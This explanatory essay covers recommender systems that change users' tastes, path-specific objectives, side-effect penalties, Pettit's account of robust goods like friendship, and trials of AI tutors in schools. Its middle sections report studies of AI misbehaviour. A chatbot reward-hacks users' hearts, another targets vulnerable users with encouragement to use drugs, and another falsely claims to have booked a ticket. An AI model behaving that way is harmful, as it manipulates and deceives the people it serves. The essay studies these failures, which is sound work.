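A *recommender system* chooses which articles, videos or songs to show people, usually to maximize clicks or viewing time. It can do this by learning what its users like, or by getting them to like whatever is easiest to supply. Either way, users get a feed that suits them, and the number of clicks can be the same. But their satisfaction is a good result only if the system didn't produce it by changing their tastes.

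A designer could reward the system for encouraging good tastes, or ask an overseer to approve each recommendation, as in MONA. Either way, someone would have to decide which tastes people should have. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid that decision by aiming for a system with no incentive to influence tastes.

### Seven clicks or ten

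Suppose a platform can show a user either a neutral feed or a provocative one, and a few weeks of the provocative feed will give the user a taste for outrage. The table shows how many clicks a day each feed gets before and after the user's taste changes.

| Feed | Clicks if tastes have not shifted | Clicks if tastes have shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7 | 3 |
| Provocative | 4 | 10 |

Ordinary reward scores each feed using the tastes that the feed produces. The neutral feed leaves the user's tastes alone and earns a reward of 7. The provocative feed changes them and earns 10 after the first few weeks, so a system that plans far enough ahead chooses it.

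A *path-specific objective* scores every feed using the tastes users would have had under a *default action*. If the default is the neutral feed, both scores come from the first column. The neutral feed gets 7 and the provocative feed gets 4, so the system chooses the neutral one.

Let a be the action, ā the default action, Z_a the tastes that follow from a, and U the number of clicks. Then:

Ordinary reward: U(a, Z_a)

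Path-specific objective: U(a, Z_ā)

The second line is a counterfactual objective because it may rely on tastes that the user never has. It doesn't penalize a feed for changing the user, so a feed that earned 8 clicks from unshifted tastes would beat the neutral feed even if it later transformed the user.

### Reading an incentive from a diagram

The name comes from *causal influence diagrams*, which show what affects what in a decision. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduces them with the example of a system that recommends how many calories someone should eat. The recommendation is a *decision node*, and the person's fitness, which the system tries to improve, is a *utility node*. Everything else, such as the person's activity and the step count from their tracker, is a *chance node*. An arrow means that one thing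 directly affects another. Arrows lead from activity to fitness and to the step count, so the system can use the step count to estimate activity. But no arrow leads from the recommendation to activity, so the system can't improve the person's fitness by changing how active they are.

The diagram for the feed has arrows from the feed to clicks, from the feed to tastes, and from tastes to clicks, so the system can raise clicks directly or by changing tastes. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if the agent's best achievable score would change when that variable took the value it would have had under a different action. Under ordinary reward, the provocative feed earns the best score, 10. It would earn only 4 if tastes were as the neutral feed leaves them, so the system has a control incentive over tastes. Such an incentive is possible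 only if arrows lead from the decision through tastes to the utility.

The path-specific objective removes the arrow from the feed to tastes and uses the tastes that would follow from the default action. This changes only the calculation, so the feed the system shows may still change the user's tastes.

The designer has to choose which parts of the world to treat this way. Farquhar and colleagues recommend it for what they call *delicate* state, where a good reward is hard to write and deliberate influence can easily do harm. People's political views are an example, since it may be unethical for a company to rank them. An asset price can be another, because the law may forbid a trading system from moving the price on purpose.

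The paper's simplest example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent would have to push them into the river to get past. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate calculates as if the person would still be on the path after a push. The short way then looks worthless, so the agent goes the long way. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

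That flexibility is useful in a recommender system, because a user whose friends have got them interested in motor racing should get racing videos. But it also means each new decision starts from the user's current tastes. If an accident or a fault gives the user a taste for outrage that would persist under a neutral feed, later scores come from the second column of the table, and the system chooses the provocative feed by 10 to 3.

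### Less drift, but not none

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in an existing simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. A system earned a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked came back more often, and all users became more interested in the kinds of article they had seen. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaced the worst systems with copies of the best. This favoured systems whose users had become more active and more predictable.

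The researchers treated users' tastes as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. They tried three ways of setting the default tastes. The first kept each user's tastes as they were at the start, the second simulated how a random feed would have changed them, and the third assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic would grow slightly at every step.

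All three slowed the change in tastes by similar amounts, the random feed by slightly more than the others. The systems predicted clicks about as accurately as before, loyalty grew as before, and training took less than 15% longer. An older method, which kept moving systems between groups of users, ended with more change in tastes. It had seemed to work better at first only because it slowed the systems' learning.

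None of the methods stopped users' tastes from changing, and even a completely random feed changed them somewhat. In this simulation people come to like whatever they see, so a system that predicts their tastes accurately keeps showing them the same topics and strengthens those tastes, even if it has no incentive to do so. The experiment is good evidence that an incentive can cause part of the change. It doesn't show how large that part is on a real platform, because the programmers wrote the rule by which the simulated users' tastes changed.

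### What the designer has to know

The diagram has to be accurate. Suppose the provocative feed also makes users anxious, and anxious users click more. If the designer leaves mood out of the diagram, the system can still get more clicks by making people anxious, even though the calculation holds their tastes fixed. Tastes and moods are also hard to observe, so the designer may have to infer them from the same clicks that the system is built to increase.

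The 4 in the table is harder to measure than the 10. A platform can measure the 10 by giving the provocative feed to a random group of users for long enough. It can measure something like the 4 on the first day, before users' tastes have had time to change. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't identify effects like the 4 over more than one step.

Suppose the provocative feed makes people open the app more often. This leads directly to more clicks, which the objective should count. It also changes people's tastes by exposing them to more articles, and the objective should exclude that effect. The designer therefore needs to know how often someone would click if they opened the app as often as people on the provocative feed do, but had the tastes of someone who had opened it only as often as people on the neutral feed. No experiment can produce such a user, but a simulation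 can, by running the same user twice and combining the results. The estimate then depends on the simulation being accurate.

The method also needs tastes to be *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable taste to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but not if you fumble with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people hear arguments from many directions. This seems optimistic for people who get most of their news from one feed.

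The problem is harder when the content that suits a user best also radicalises them. Suppose a third feed earns 8 clicks from the user's existing tastes and makes the user more extreme as a side effect. The path-specific objective scores this feed at 8 and the neutral feed at 7, so the system chooses the third feed and radicalises the user, even though it has no incentive to radicalise them.

### Which default?

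So far the default has been the neutral feed. Suppose instead that the platform has shown the provocative feed for years, and its designers use "carry on as before" as the default. Both scores now come from the second column, where the provocative feed scores 10 and the neutral feed scores 3. The users and the formula are the same, but changing the default has changed which feed the users get.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend taking the default from a policy that the designer trusts, if it's possible to simulate what that policy would do. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) start from an ideal, which is how people's tastes would develop if they could see and digest everything available, with no system choosing for them. Nobody can collect data on such people, so Carroll and colleagues use a random feed as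 an approximation. This removes the recommender's influence but not that of whoever filled the catalogue, so if most of the available videos are provocative, most of the videos in the feed will be too.

Research on *side effects*, the damage that an agent does on the way to its goal, has studied the choice of default most closely. A common method there is to subtract a penalty for the difference between the actual state and a *baseline* state:

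reward − β × (distance from the baseline)

Here β sets how much the difference matters. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) show how several natural baselines go wrong.

If the baseline is the state of the world at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. In a simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so under some versions of the penalty the agent takes the sushi off the belt. A recommender system with this baseline would try to stop a teenager's tastes from changing as they grow up. Carroll and colleagues warn against a system that tries to keep people's preferences static.

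The baseline could instead be what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The agent then has no reason to take the sushi. But in another test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. Under many versions of the penalty, the agent takes the vase off, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt, where it goes on to break.

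The agent does this because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step the vase is intact after the point when it would have broken, and 15 such steps remain. The agent scores 50 − 15 = 35 if it keeps the vase safe, and 50 − 3 = 47 if the vase is broken after 3 of those steps. In the second case, the final state matches the baseline, but the agent keeps the 50-point reward for the rescue.

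Something similar could happen with tastes. A music app might get a reward when a pupil passes a jazz exam, and a penalty for every day the pupil's tastes differ from what they would otherwise have been. The app would then have a reason to steer the pupil back to pop after the exam. A path-specific objective avoids this particular problem because it ignores the system's effect on tastes and so gives no reward for undoing a change.

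Krakovna and colleagues prefer a third baseline, which compares each step with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The rescued vase then counts as a deviation only once, when the agent takes it off the belt, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. But Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a weakness in this baseline too. For example, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing more, so the baseline includes the broken vase and the agent has no reason to close the door. They therefore recommend going back to a baseline of doing nothing from the start.

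This reintroduces the agent that undoes its own work. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) argues that undoing an action is sometimes right, as with closing the door, and that the reward should specify when it isn't. Suppose the agent earns 5 points for every step with an intact vase, instead of 50 for lifting it off. Over the same 15 steps, the agent scores 15 × (5 − 1) = 60 if it keeps the vase safe and 12 if it lets the vase break after 3 steps. This works when the good result is something the agent can preserve, like a vase or a pupil's enjoyment of jazz.

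A baseline only describes what happens by default, which needn't be good or even safe. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out in the 2018 paper that an agent with that baseline wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Similarly, if a feed's user would come to believe a conspiracy theory without the system, a baseline of doing nothing treats the conspiracist's tastes as the natural ones.

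### Putting a price on changed tastes

Carroll and colleagues use defaults differently from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt. Their system still gets credit for clicks from the tastes it produces, but it also gets credit for how well its recommendations would suit the user's original tastes and the tastes the user would have had with a random feed. In the worked example, suppose the original and random-feed tastes are both the unshifted tastes, and the three parts of the score count equally. The neutral feed then scores 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 and the provocative feed scores 10 + 4 + 4 = 18.

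The neutral feed wins, but the scores are close. If the provocative feed earned 14 clicks after the shift, it would win by 22 to 21. A path-specific objective would still give the provocative feed 4. The combined score therefore penalizes changing people's tastes, but a system that maximizes it will still change them if the gain is large enough.

The 2022 paper also offers a way to estimate the missing numbers. A model learns from past feeds and choices how users' preferences develop, then predicts how a new system would affect them before anyone deploys it. In tests on simulated users, a system trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 for engagement but only 6.33 on the sum of the three measures. A system trained on the sum scored 5.28 for engagement and 16.05 on the sum. The second system's higher sum is expected, since it was trained on that measure. The drop of about 30% in engagement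 is more informative, and a company might be reluctant to accept it.

The results were nearly as good when the system relied on the learned model of users instead of the true one. But the researchers assumed they knew how users choose between items given their tastes, and they built the simulation to reward manipulation.

### Learning to enjoy harder music

Now suppose the neutral feed is a playlist of pop songs and the other feed is string quartets. The listener finds quartets difficult and would play only 4 a day at first. After some months they would play 10, and would enjoy them more than they ever enjoyed pop. The numbers are the same as in the table, so pop scores higher on the path-specific objective, by 7 to 4. The objective doesn't count the listener's later enjoyment of quartets, because that enjoyment depends on a change in taste.

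Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make the general point that retelling the story behind an example can turn unwelcome influence into welcome influence without changing the mathematics. A rule based only on how much a user with each set of tastes would like each feed therefore can't distinguish the music teacher from the provocateur. They differ in whether the listener wanted to learn, knew what the system was doing and could stop. An objective can use these facts about the history only if someone records them.

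The 2024 paper compares eight objectives for people whose preferences change. Five of them show the range.

| Objective | Preferences that judge what happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to create preferences that are easy to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Successful manipulation counts in the system's favour |
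| Initial reward | Those the person started with | The person may never get to change their mind |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Improvement on the natural course earns no credit |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

In one example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step at −100, but once he is a believer he rates each further step at +100. Over three steps the real-time reward is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 for leaving him alone, so a system maximizing it would influence him. A system maximizing initial reward, which uses the preferences Bob has when the system meets him, would leave him alone if it met him before his conversion but keep him a believer if it met him afterwards.

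Carroll and colleagues class the path-specific objective under natural shifts reward, and two of their examples show that such an objective can do harm as well as miss opportunities. In one, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. Without the system, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. Under those preferences, the system's best action is to push him into poetry and keep him there. His misery doesn't count, because it comes from preferences he has only because the system acted.

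The other example is clickbait, which gets more clicks at first but makes users trust the platform less. Suppose honest headlines earn 6 clicks a day, while clickbait earns 8 from a trusting user and 3 from a disappointed one. Over five days, honest headlines earn 30 and clickbait earns 8 + 4 × 3 = 20, so a system with ordinary long-term reward avoids clickbait. If the designer treats trust as delicate and holds it at its default level, clickbait scores 5 × 8 = 40, so the system chooses it. The incentive to influence the user's trust had protected them from clickbait. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt avoided this problem in their experiment by leaving loyalty out of the delicate state.

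The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, allows a system to influence someone only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one for which any alternative that scores higher under some preferences scores lower under others. It rejects the quartets because they score 4 with the listener's present tastes, while pop scores 7. But it would accept a mixed playlist that scored 7 with present tastes and 6 with the later ones, since pop alone scores 7 and 3. Similarly, a teacher might include a quartet whenever the pupil wouldn't mind.

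Most people would also let the listener decide whether their tastes should change. Someone who says "I'd like to learn to enjoy this" has a preference about how their preferences should change, and Carroll and colleagues say their framework can't express such a preference directly. A designer could add a rule that gives credit for changes the listener asked for beforehand. The system would then have an incentive to prompt such requests, so the designer would need to treat the listener's wish to change as delicate too.

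Listeners can also try to steer the system, for instance by playing quartets before they have come to enjoy them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose clicks don't always reflect what they really want. The user can align an engagement-maximising algorithm with their real interests only if they look far enough ahead. Below that threshold, they end up aligned with the algorithm's objective.

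### Hearts and thumbs-up

Chatbot developers have begun to train on users' reactions, as recommender systems train on clicks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict which replies users would give a heart, and used its predictions as part of a chatbot's reward. In a live test, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The chatbot's tone became noticeably more bubbly, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. With too much weight on hearts, it learned to end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

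This is clear evidence of reward hacking, since people often leave a heart when they say goodbye, but weaker evidence that the chatbot changed what people like. The researchers could have tested that by moving some users back to the original chatbot and checking whether they had become harder to please.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had earlier found much worse behaviour with simulated users. One chatbot learned to encourage drug use in users who would reward it for this. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to recognise them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Filtering the training data with another model helped somewhat, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that an average over all users can hide serious harm to a few, though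 because the users were simulated, it can't show how often such manipulation happens in practice.

A path-specific objective would be hard to apply to a chatbot. With videos, the designer can at least try to separate the clicks that come from suiting the user's existing tastes from those that come from changing them. But a chatbot does most of its good by changing what people believe. In another of Williams and colleagues' tests, a chatbot failed to book a ticket and learned to say that it had succeeded. The lie earned a good rating by giving the user a false belief. A true answer also earns its rating by changing what the user believes, so holding the user's beliefs at their default would remove the credit for both.

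Waiting before asking for a rating might help, as it did with the shopping assistants, whose customers had by then learned what they had really bought. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some evidence from real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general.

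Conversations that had actually distorted people's value judgements or actions, however, got a much lower share of thumbs-up than usual, so later ratings might catch some of that harm. But those that had distorted people's picture of reality still got a higher share than average. A likely reason is that people who believe something false don't yet know they have anything to complain about.

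## A friend who would have deserted you: goods that depend on what would have happened

People who believe something false may find out later and complain, but you may never learn that a friend would have deserted you in hard times, because the hard times may never come. Suppose two friends, Ruth and Frank, give you exactly the same help for a lifetime. They drive you to the airport, lend you money and sit with you when you are ill, and it is never much trouble for either of them. Ruth would have done it all even if it had been a great nuisance, but Frank would have stopped returning your calls.

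Most people would say that only Ruth was a real friend. The philosopher Philip Pettit explains the difference in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015). A *thin* good is a benefit that someone can provide on a single occasion, such as a favour or a true answer. A *rich* good is the reliable provision of a thin good across a range of possible situations, most of which never arise. Friendship is the reliable provision of favours in this sense, so Frank was not your friend, even though he did you favours all your life. Similarly, honesty is the reliable provision of truth-telling, and respect is the reliable provision of non-interference.

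Immunity to a disease works in a similar way. Two people may both go through life without catching measles, one because of antibodies and the other by luck. Pettit (2018), in *Three Mistakes about Doing Good (and Bad)*, points out that being immune consists in having the antibodies, which don't cause immunity at some later time. Likewise, Ruth's loyalty makes her favours acts of friendship when she does them, rather than causing them to become friendship later, so the dependence is constitutive.

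You may doubt that Frank's secret unreliability made you worse off. If pleasure is the only good, it didn't, because you enjoyed both friendships equally. Pettit assumes, without argument, that some goods of this kind matter apart from pleasure, and anyone who rejects that assumption can count the favours instead.

### Which situations count

Nobody helps a friend in every possible situation, and friendship doesn't require it. Pettit counts only situations in which you still need the help, the friend has no excuse such as being unable to act, and there is no much weightier reason against helping. Ruth isn't disloyal if she misses your move because she is in hospital, but inconvenience wouldn't excuse her. In *A Morality Fit for Humans*, Pettit (2023) recalls an old joke about a friend who will help you move an apartment but may have questions if you ask for help moving a body.

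The reliability doesn't have to last forever. If Ruth would help you in any relevant situation this year, she is your friend this year, even if you later drift apart.

Real people fall short of the ideal, so Pettit counts someone as a friend if they would help in most of the relevant situations, or would be likely to help in each. The boundary is vague, but a single refusal for the sake of convenience is enough to show that someone is a fair-weather friend.

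### Why a history can't tell them apart

Ruth's history and Frank's are the same, so any utility function U(h) over histories gives them the same score. A more detailed record wouldn't help. Even a record of Frank's private thoughts might contain nothing suspicious, since he may never have had a reason to think about deserting you.

The score therefore has to depend on the friend's policy π, including what they would do in situations that never arise. Averaging U(h) over all the histories a policy might produce partly does this, because Frank's policy would sometimes lead to desertion if hard times had some chance of happening. But the difference in score shrinks as that chance falls, and disappears when it reaches zero. A function that takes policies as input can still give different values to two policies that differ only in states neither ever visits. Subramani, Williams and colleagues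 (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that no ranking based only on the probabilities of histories can distinguish such policies.

A simple score of this kind adds up what the friend would do in three situations:

S(π) = w₁b₁(π) + w₂b₂(π) + w₃b₃(π)

Here bᵢ(π) is 1 if a friend with policy π would help in situation i, and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. In the first situation, helping is easy. In the second, it would ruin the friend's holiday. In the third, you are in public disgrace, and helping would damage the friend's reputation. Suppose the chances of these situations are 97%, 2% and 1%, and only the first ever happens. A third friend, Tom, would give up a holiday for you but not his reputation.

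| Friend | Would help in | Score for what happened | Score weighted by chance | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | All three situations | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tom | The first two | 1 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Frank | The first only | 1 | 0.97 | 0.33 |

Weighting each possible history by its chance gives the average of U(h), and by that measure Frank is almost as good a friend as Ruth. Equal weights are closer to Pettit's view that people who value a friendship care about unlikely situations as much as likely ones.

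The figures 0.67 and 0.33 don't measure anything, however. Pettit holds that more reliable help does more good, but sees no plausible way of measuring how much more. Any positive weights would put the three friends in the same order, because Ruth would help wherever Tom would, and Tom wherever Frank would. But suppose Nina would stand by you in disgrace but wouldn't give up a holiday for you. Whether she ranks above Tom depends entirely on the weights, and there may be no right answer.

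Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive kinds of objective in general. This score is easier to optimise because it equals the ordinary average of U(h) in an artificial world where each situation occurs with probability wᵢ. A designer who could stage all three situations could therefore train an agent on the score by ordinary methods, provided the agent couldn't tell a staged situation from a real one.

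The friendship score compares what the same policy would do in different situations. Nothing could replace this comparison, because what Ruth would have done is part of what you wanted from her. A path-specific objective instead keeps the situation fixed and compares an action with a default action, to stop a recommender system from gaining by changing people's tastes. A designer with another way to remove that incentive could drop the comparison.

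### The same help for other reasons

Pettit adds that a friend has to help because you are their friend. Someone who helps out of self-interest, or out of goodwill towards everybody, only acts as if they were a friend. The score can often reflect this difference if it includes situations in which they would act differently from a friend. A self-interested helper would stop when there was nothing to gain, and a philanthropist would leave you for a stranger who needed the help slightly more.

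S(π) can't capture every difference. Hurley, in a review of *The Robust Demands of the Good*, imagines a stranger who has been permanently conditioned, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, to do you favours even more reliably than your friends do. You might be glad of the favours, but you wouldn't have gained a friend. The stranger would do whatever Ruth would do in every relevant situation, so S(π) is 1 for both.

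Pettit could answer that the stranger isn't responding to the reasons that move a friend. That seems right, but then the score must include information about why people act as well as what they would do. The problem is less serious when people mainly want the thin good. For example, a court that needs a truthful witness would lose little if the witness told the truth out of unbreakable habit.

Hurley also raises a problem with Pettit's wider moral theory. Pettit is a consequentialist, but a person who calculated what would be best for everyone before every favour would be a poor friend. Pettit therefore proposes *standby control*. A doorkeeper can guard a door while reading a book, as long as any noise would make them look up. Similarly, a good person can help friends without calculating, and reconsider only when a warning sign appears.

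It is hard to decide how sensitive the warning should be. If it goes off whenever helping a friend would be slightly worse for the world, this person will desert you as readily as Frank would, though for nobler reasons. If it goes off only for serious wrongs, such as hiding a body, the friendship survives but the person sometimes does less good than they could. Hurley's objection is convincing, and it applies to anyone who wants an agent to maximise the general good and also be loyal to particular people, because the agent can't fully do both.

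### Is reliability just a better chance of help?

A rival view is that people value reliability only because it makes benefits more likely. On this view, if the benefits are favours, each situation should be weighted by its probability. Suppose Frank is also more generous than Ruth, and his help in easy times is worth 1.1 instead of 1. His average is then 0.97 × 1.1, or about 1.07, which is higher than Ruth's 1.00. Comparing these averages makes sense when choosing a removal firm, but it would be an odd way to decide who your real friends were.

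Pettit's own explanation is that people want protection from the whims of others. A virus doesn't choose whom to infect, so people want a vaccine only to make illness less likely. When a benefit depends on someone else's will, people also want it not to depend on that person's mood or advantage.

Defenders of the rival view reply that a friend can always end the friendship, so you remain at their mercy. Love can even make people more vulnerable. In 2018 Pettit answered that he had never meant to explain why people form such relationships. He had claimed that once you depend on somebody, you are safer if they don't ask each time whether helping you is worth their while. He also argued that the rival view comes close to his own if it counts acts of friendship instead of favours, because a favour is an act of friendship only if the person would have helped in other situations too. This is a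 good answer to that version of the view, but it doesn't answer someone who counts only favours.

Hurley raises a harder problem for the explanation, which is that a wish for protection gives you a reason to want loyal friends but no obvious reason to be loyal yourself. Frank enjoys Ruth's loyalty without the burden of returning it, and he is better off as long as nobody finds out.

### When good intentions aren't enough

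Respect doesn't fit the pattern as neatly as friendship. Pettit's book treats it as reliable non-interference in choices such as what to say and whom to meet. One objector argues that this makes respect indistinguishable from freedom, which Pettit's earlier work defined in much the same way. The objector proposes a different thin good: treating people as able to give and respond to reasons. An employer who never interferes with the staff, because he thinks their opinions are worthless, would meet Pettit's standard but not the objector's.

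Pettit largely accepted the proposal in 2018, explaining that he had chosen non-interference for simplicity. He added that respect doesn't require constant discussion. Two people can climb a mountain in silence and still respect each other, provided that either would use reasons, not threats or tricks, if they wanted to change the other's mind. This changes which behaviour earns bᵢ = 1 in the score.

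Pettit and the objector agree that respect also requires legal protection. In Pettit's example, from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald is devoted to his wife Nora and has no wish to control her, but the law of their time would let him. Nora can read and dress as she likes only because he permits it. If Torvald is scored only on what he would do while he remains devoted, he gets a perfect score. Nora still lacks respect in Pettit's sense, because only Torvald's goodwill protects her.

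The score must therefore depend on what Torvald *could* do as well as what he *would* do. The modal rewards that Skalse and Abate describe are part of the solution. They have the form R(s, a, τ), where τ stands for the rules that determine what each action leads to, so they can change when the law takes away Torvald's power. But they give Ruth and Frank the same reward, because the two take the same actions in the same world. A full score for respect would need to depend on both π and τ.

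The two sides still disagree about whether respect sets limits on what people may do to bring about good results, as Nozick's side constraints do. Pettit treats respect as one good among others, and would suspend it if disrespectful actions were the only way to save life on Earth.

### Creating needs in order to meet them

In *Consequentialism and Robust Goods*, Andrić (2019) argues that Pettit's theory fails because it implies very implausible value judgements. A theory of this type could run into trouble with manufactured needs. Suppose you hide a friend's car keys so that you can drive her to work. You then drive her, and would have done so even at great inconvenience. If each act of friendship adds value to the world, hiding the keys created an opportunity to add value. Pettit seems to encourage this conclusion in his 2018 replies, where he says that people should, other things being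 equal, promote such acts as much as possible.

The same replies suggest a solution. It's good to keep a promise once you've made it, but that doesn't make it good to have made the promise. Likewise, help may be good once someone needs it, without making it good that they need it. An objective can represent this by subtracting a point for each unmet need instead of adding one for each need met. Hiding the keys and then driving your friend to work scores 0, the same as leaving the keys alone. S(π) doesn't reward hiding the keys either, because its weights are fixed in advance and don't depend on which situations occur.

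However, subtracting points for unmet needs gives no credit for having friends. If the objective counts only the needs of one's friends, a hermit scores 0 too. Pettit says people enter relationships for independent reasons, so an objective meant to encourage friendship would have to include those reasons separately.

### Finding out what someone would do

Pettit compares a respectful person to a heating system that would keep a building at the right temperature in almost any weather. An engineer can find out how the system would cope with a freezing night by cooling the sensor or studying the wiring, but to find out how a person would act in different circumstances, we usually have to wait for those circumstances to arise.

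You learn almost nothing about a friend's loyalty from easy favours. Suppose you think a new friend is equally likely to be loyal or fair-weather. Both types help whenever helping is easy, so after a hundred easy favours the chance of loyalty is still 50%. Suppose also that when helping is hard, a loyal friend helps 95% of the time (sometimes there is a genuine excuse) and a fair-weather friend helps 10% of the time. If your friend helps once when it is hard, the chance of loyalty rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. If your friend refuses, it falls to about 5%.

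This calculation assumes that the fair-weather friend isn't trying to look loyal. Someone who expects to inherit your house will give up many holidays to help you. If such a person helps in 90% of hard situations, one demanding favour raises the chance of loyalty only from 50% to 51%. A sacrifice is good evidence of loyalty only if an impostor would think it outweighed the expected reward. That is why people often say they learned who their friends were after losing their money, when there was nothing left to inherit.

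You could test whether a friend would desert you by staging a disaster, such as pretending to be bankrupt. But a false friend who suspected a test would behave perfectly. A loyal friend would suffer real worry and might reasonably end the friendship on learning the truth. Even an accurate result would soon be out of date, since people change.

Other evidence is easier to get. You can watch how someone treats people who are in trouble and have nothing to offer, and listen to how they make decisions. Pettit thinks that friendship keeps certain calculations out of a person's mind, so if a friend visibly weighs up whether you are still worth the effort, that is evidence that they might desert you. But a careful impostor can learn to be kind to strangers when you are watching, and to agree without hesitating. If Frank goes on expecting an inheritance until the day you die, he may pass every test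 you could reasonably set.

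## Mathematics when a machine supplies the answers

It is easier to find out what a pupil can do than what a friend would do, because a teacher who suspects that a chatbot did the homework can set an exam without the chatbot.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

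The groups differed only in what they could use during practice. Some classes had just their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, OpenAI's GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. A third group had GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give hints instead of answers. Teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and notes on common mistakes.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score without help |
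|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% relative to the textbook group, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. But in the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, which had never had a chatbot, and the GPT Tutor group did no better than the textbook group.

The most common message pupils sent to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues asked it the same question, it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes could have misled the pupils, but the researchers think they learned less mainly because they relied on the chatbot instead of thinking for themselves. Pupils with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

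An objective that scored the practice sheets would therefore rank GPT Tutor first and the textbooks last, and a questionnaire about learning would have missed the harm. The practice sheets were the wrong end state to score, because the school wants pupils who can solve such problems at the end of the course. The exam can detect the harm because the learning process matters mostly as a means to that ability. A pupil who somehow acquired it from a chatbot would be no worse off.

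### What an exam has to rule out

Trials of AI tutors in 2026 had mixed results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, where teachers in half the classrooms built some of their mathematics lessons around Google's Gemini for about eight weeks. Pupils in those classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests. Pupils sought direct answers in only 5% of their conversations with Gemini.

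At a large American university, by contrast, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that, among sections of the same course, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90. The results probably differ because the tutor in Sierra Leone was part of a lesson that a teacher led, while the university students seem to have used theirs in place of other study.

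In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), university teachers designed their own AI tools, and most teachers made students attempt a problem before getting the answer. Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (plausible range 0.06 to 0.59), but the trial couldn't show which designs worked.

The researchers left ten sets of results out of this analysis because students could have used AI during the assessments. Although unplanned exclusions are usually suspect, this one seems justified because a chatbot can fill in an exam paper as easily as a practice sheet. So even what an exam score shows depends on how the student got the answers. Exams help because an invigilator has to watch only an hour or two of work, rather than a whole term's.

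The exam also has to come late enough to show whether the knowledge lasts. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates write an essay on an unfamiliar topic, some with AI and some without, and then tested them without help, immediately and a week later. Access to AI raised scores on both tests, but the gain lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had let it write for them. The students chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of this result. Still, a school that tested only on the day would have credited some students with knowledge that faded within a week.

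### Proofs from machines

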